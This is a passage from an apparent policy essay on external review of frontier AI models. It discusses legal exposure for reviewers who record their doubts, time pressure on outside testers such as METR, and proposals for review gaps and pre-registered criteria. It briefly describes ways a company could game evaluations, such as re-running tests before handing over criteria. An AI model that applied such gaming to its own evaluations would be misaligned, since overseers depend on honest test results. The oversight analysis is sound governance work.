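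Cotra's approach helps readers check for bias by showing them which evidence the assessor gave little weight. Apollo Research's approach requires a company to commit to a claim before the assessor tests it, which leaves less room to reinterpret the claim afterwards. The two approaches are compatible when the claim is precise enough to be proven wrong.

### Candor and deadlines

Reviewers who have to put their doubts in writing may worry that those doubts will be used in court. After an accident, a lawyer could present "I think there is a 5 percent chance that we are wrong" as proof that the company knew of the risk. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company whose internal files are full of doubt therefore can't safely publish a confident verdict. It could publish the doubts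 too, but a cautious lawyer might advise reviewers not to write them down.

Other fields have dealt with this by protecting such records. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA can often avoid penalties, and a 2005 law keeps many hospital safety reports out of lawsuits. A similar rule could protect AI reviewers' sealed judgments and drafts, as long as a regulator or an outside assessor could still read them. But people harmed by a model would then find it harder to prove that the company had ignored a warning.

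Deadlines are a problem even for reviewers with nothing to fear from a court. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their 2025 release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. An objection raised that late may have to be very strong to change anything.

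The release may also be the wrong deadline, because some of the worst dangers could arise months earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Reasons can go out of date quickly, too. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report described the situation on July 15, and that a month's delay now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

A regulator could instead require a minimum gap, say ten working days, between the finished reasons and the decision. During that time an assessor could read the file, and the company couldn't announce a launch date. Reviewers could still make up their minds first and write the reasons afterwards, and a language model could produce the 60 pages and a convincing set of drafts the same day.

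The order of the criteria and the test results is much harder to fake. Each test leaves a time-stamped log, and if an outsider already holds the criteria, the expected scores and the rule for combining the scores, nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The outsider would still need the complete logs to check that the company hadn't run the same tests before handing over the criteria.
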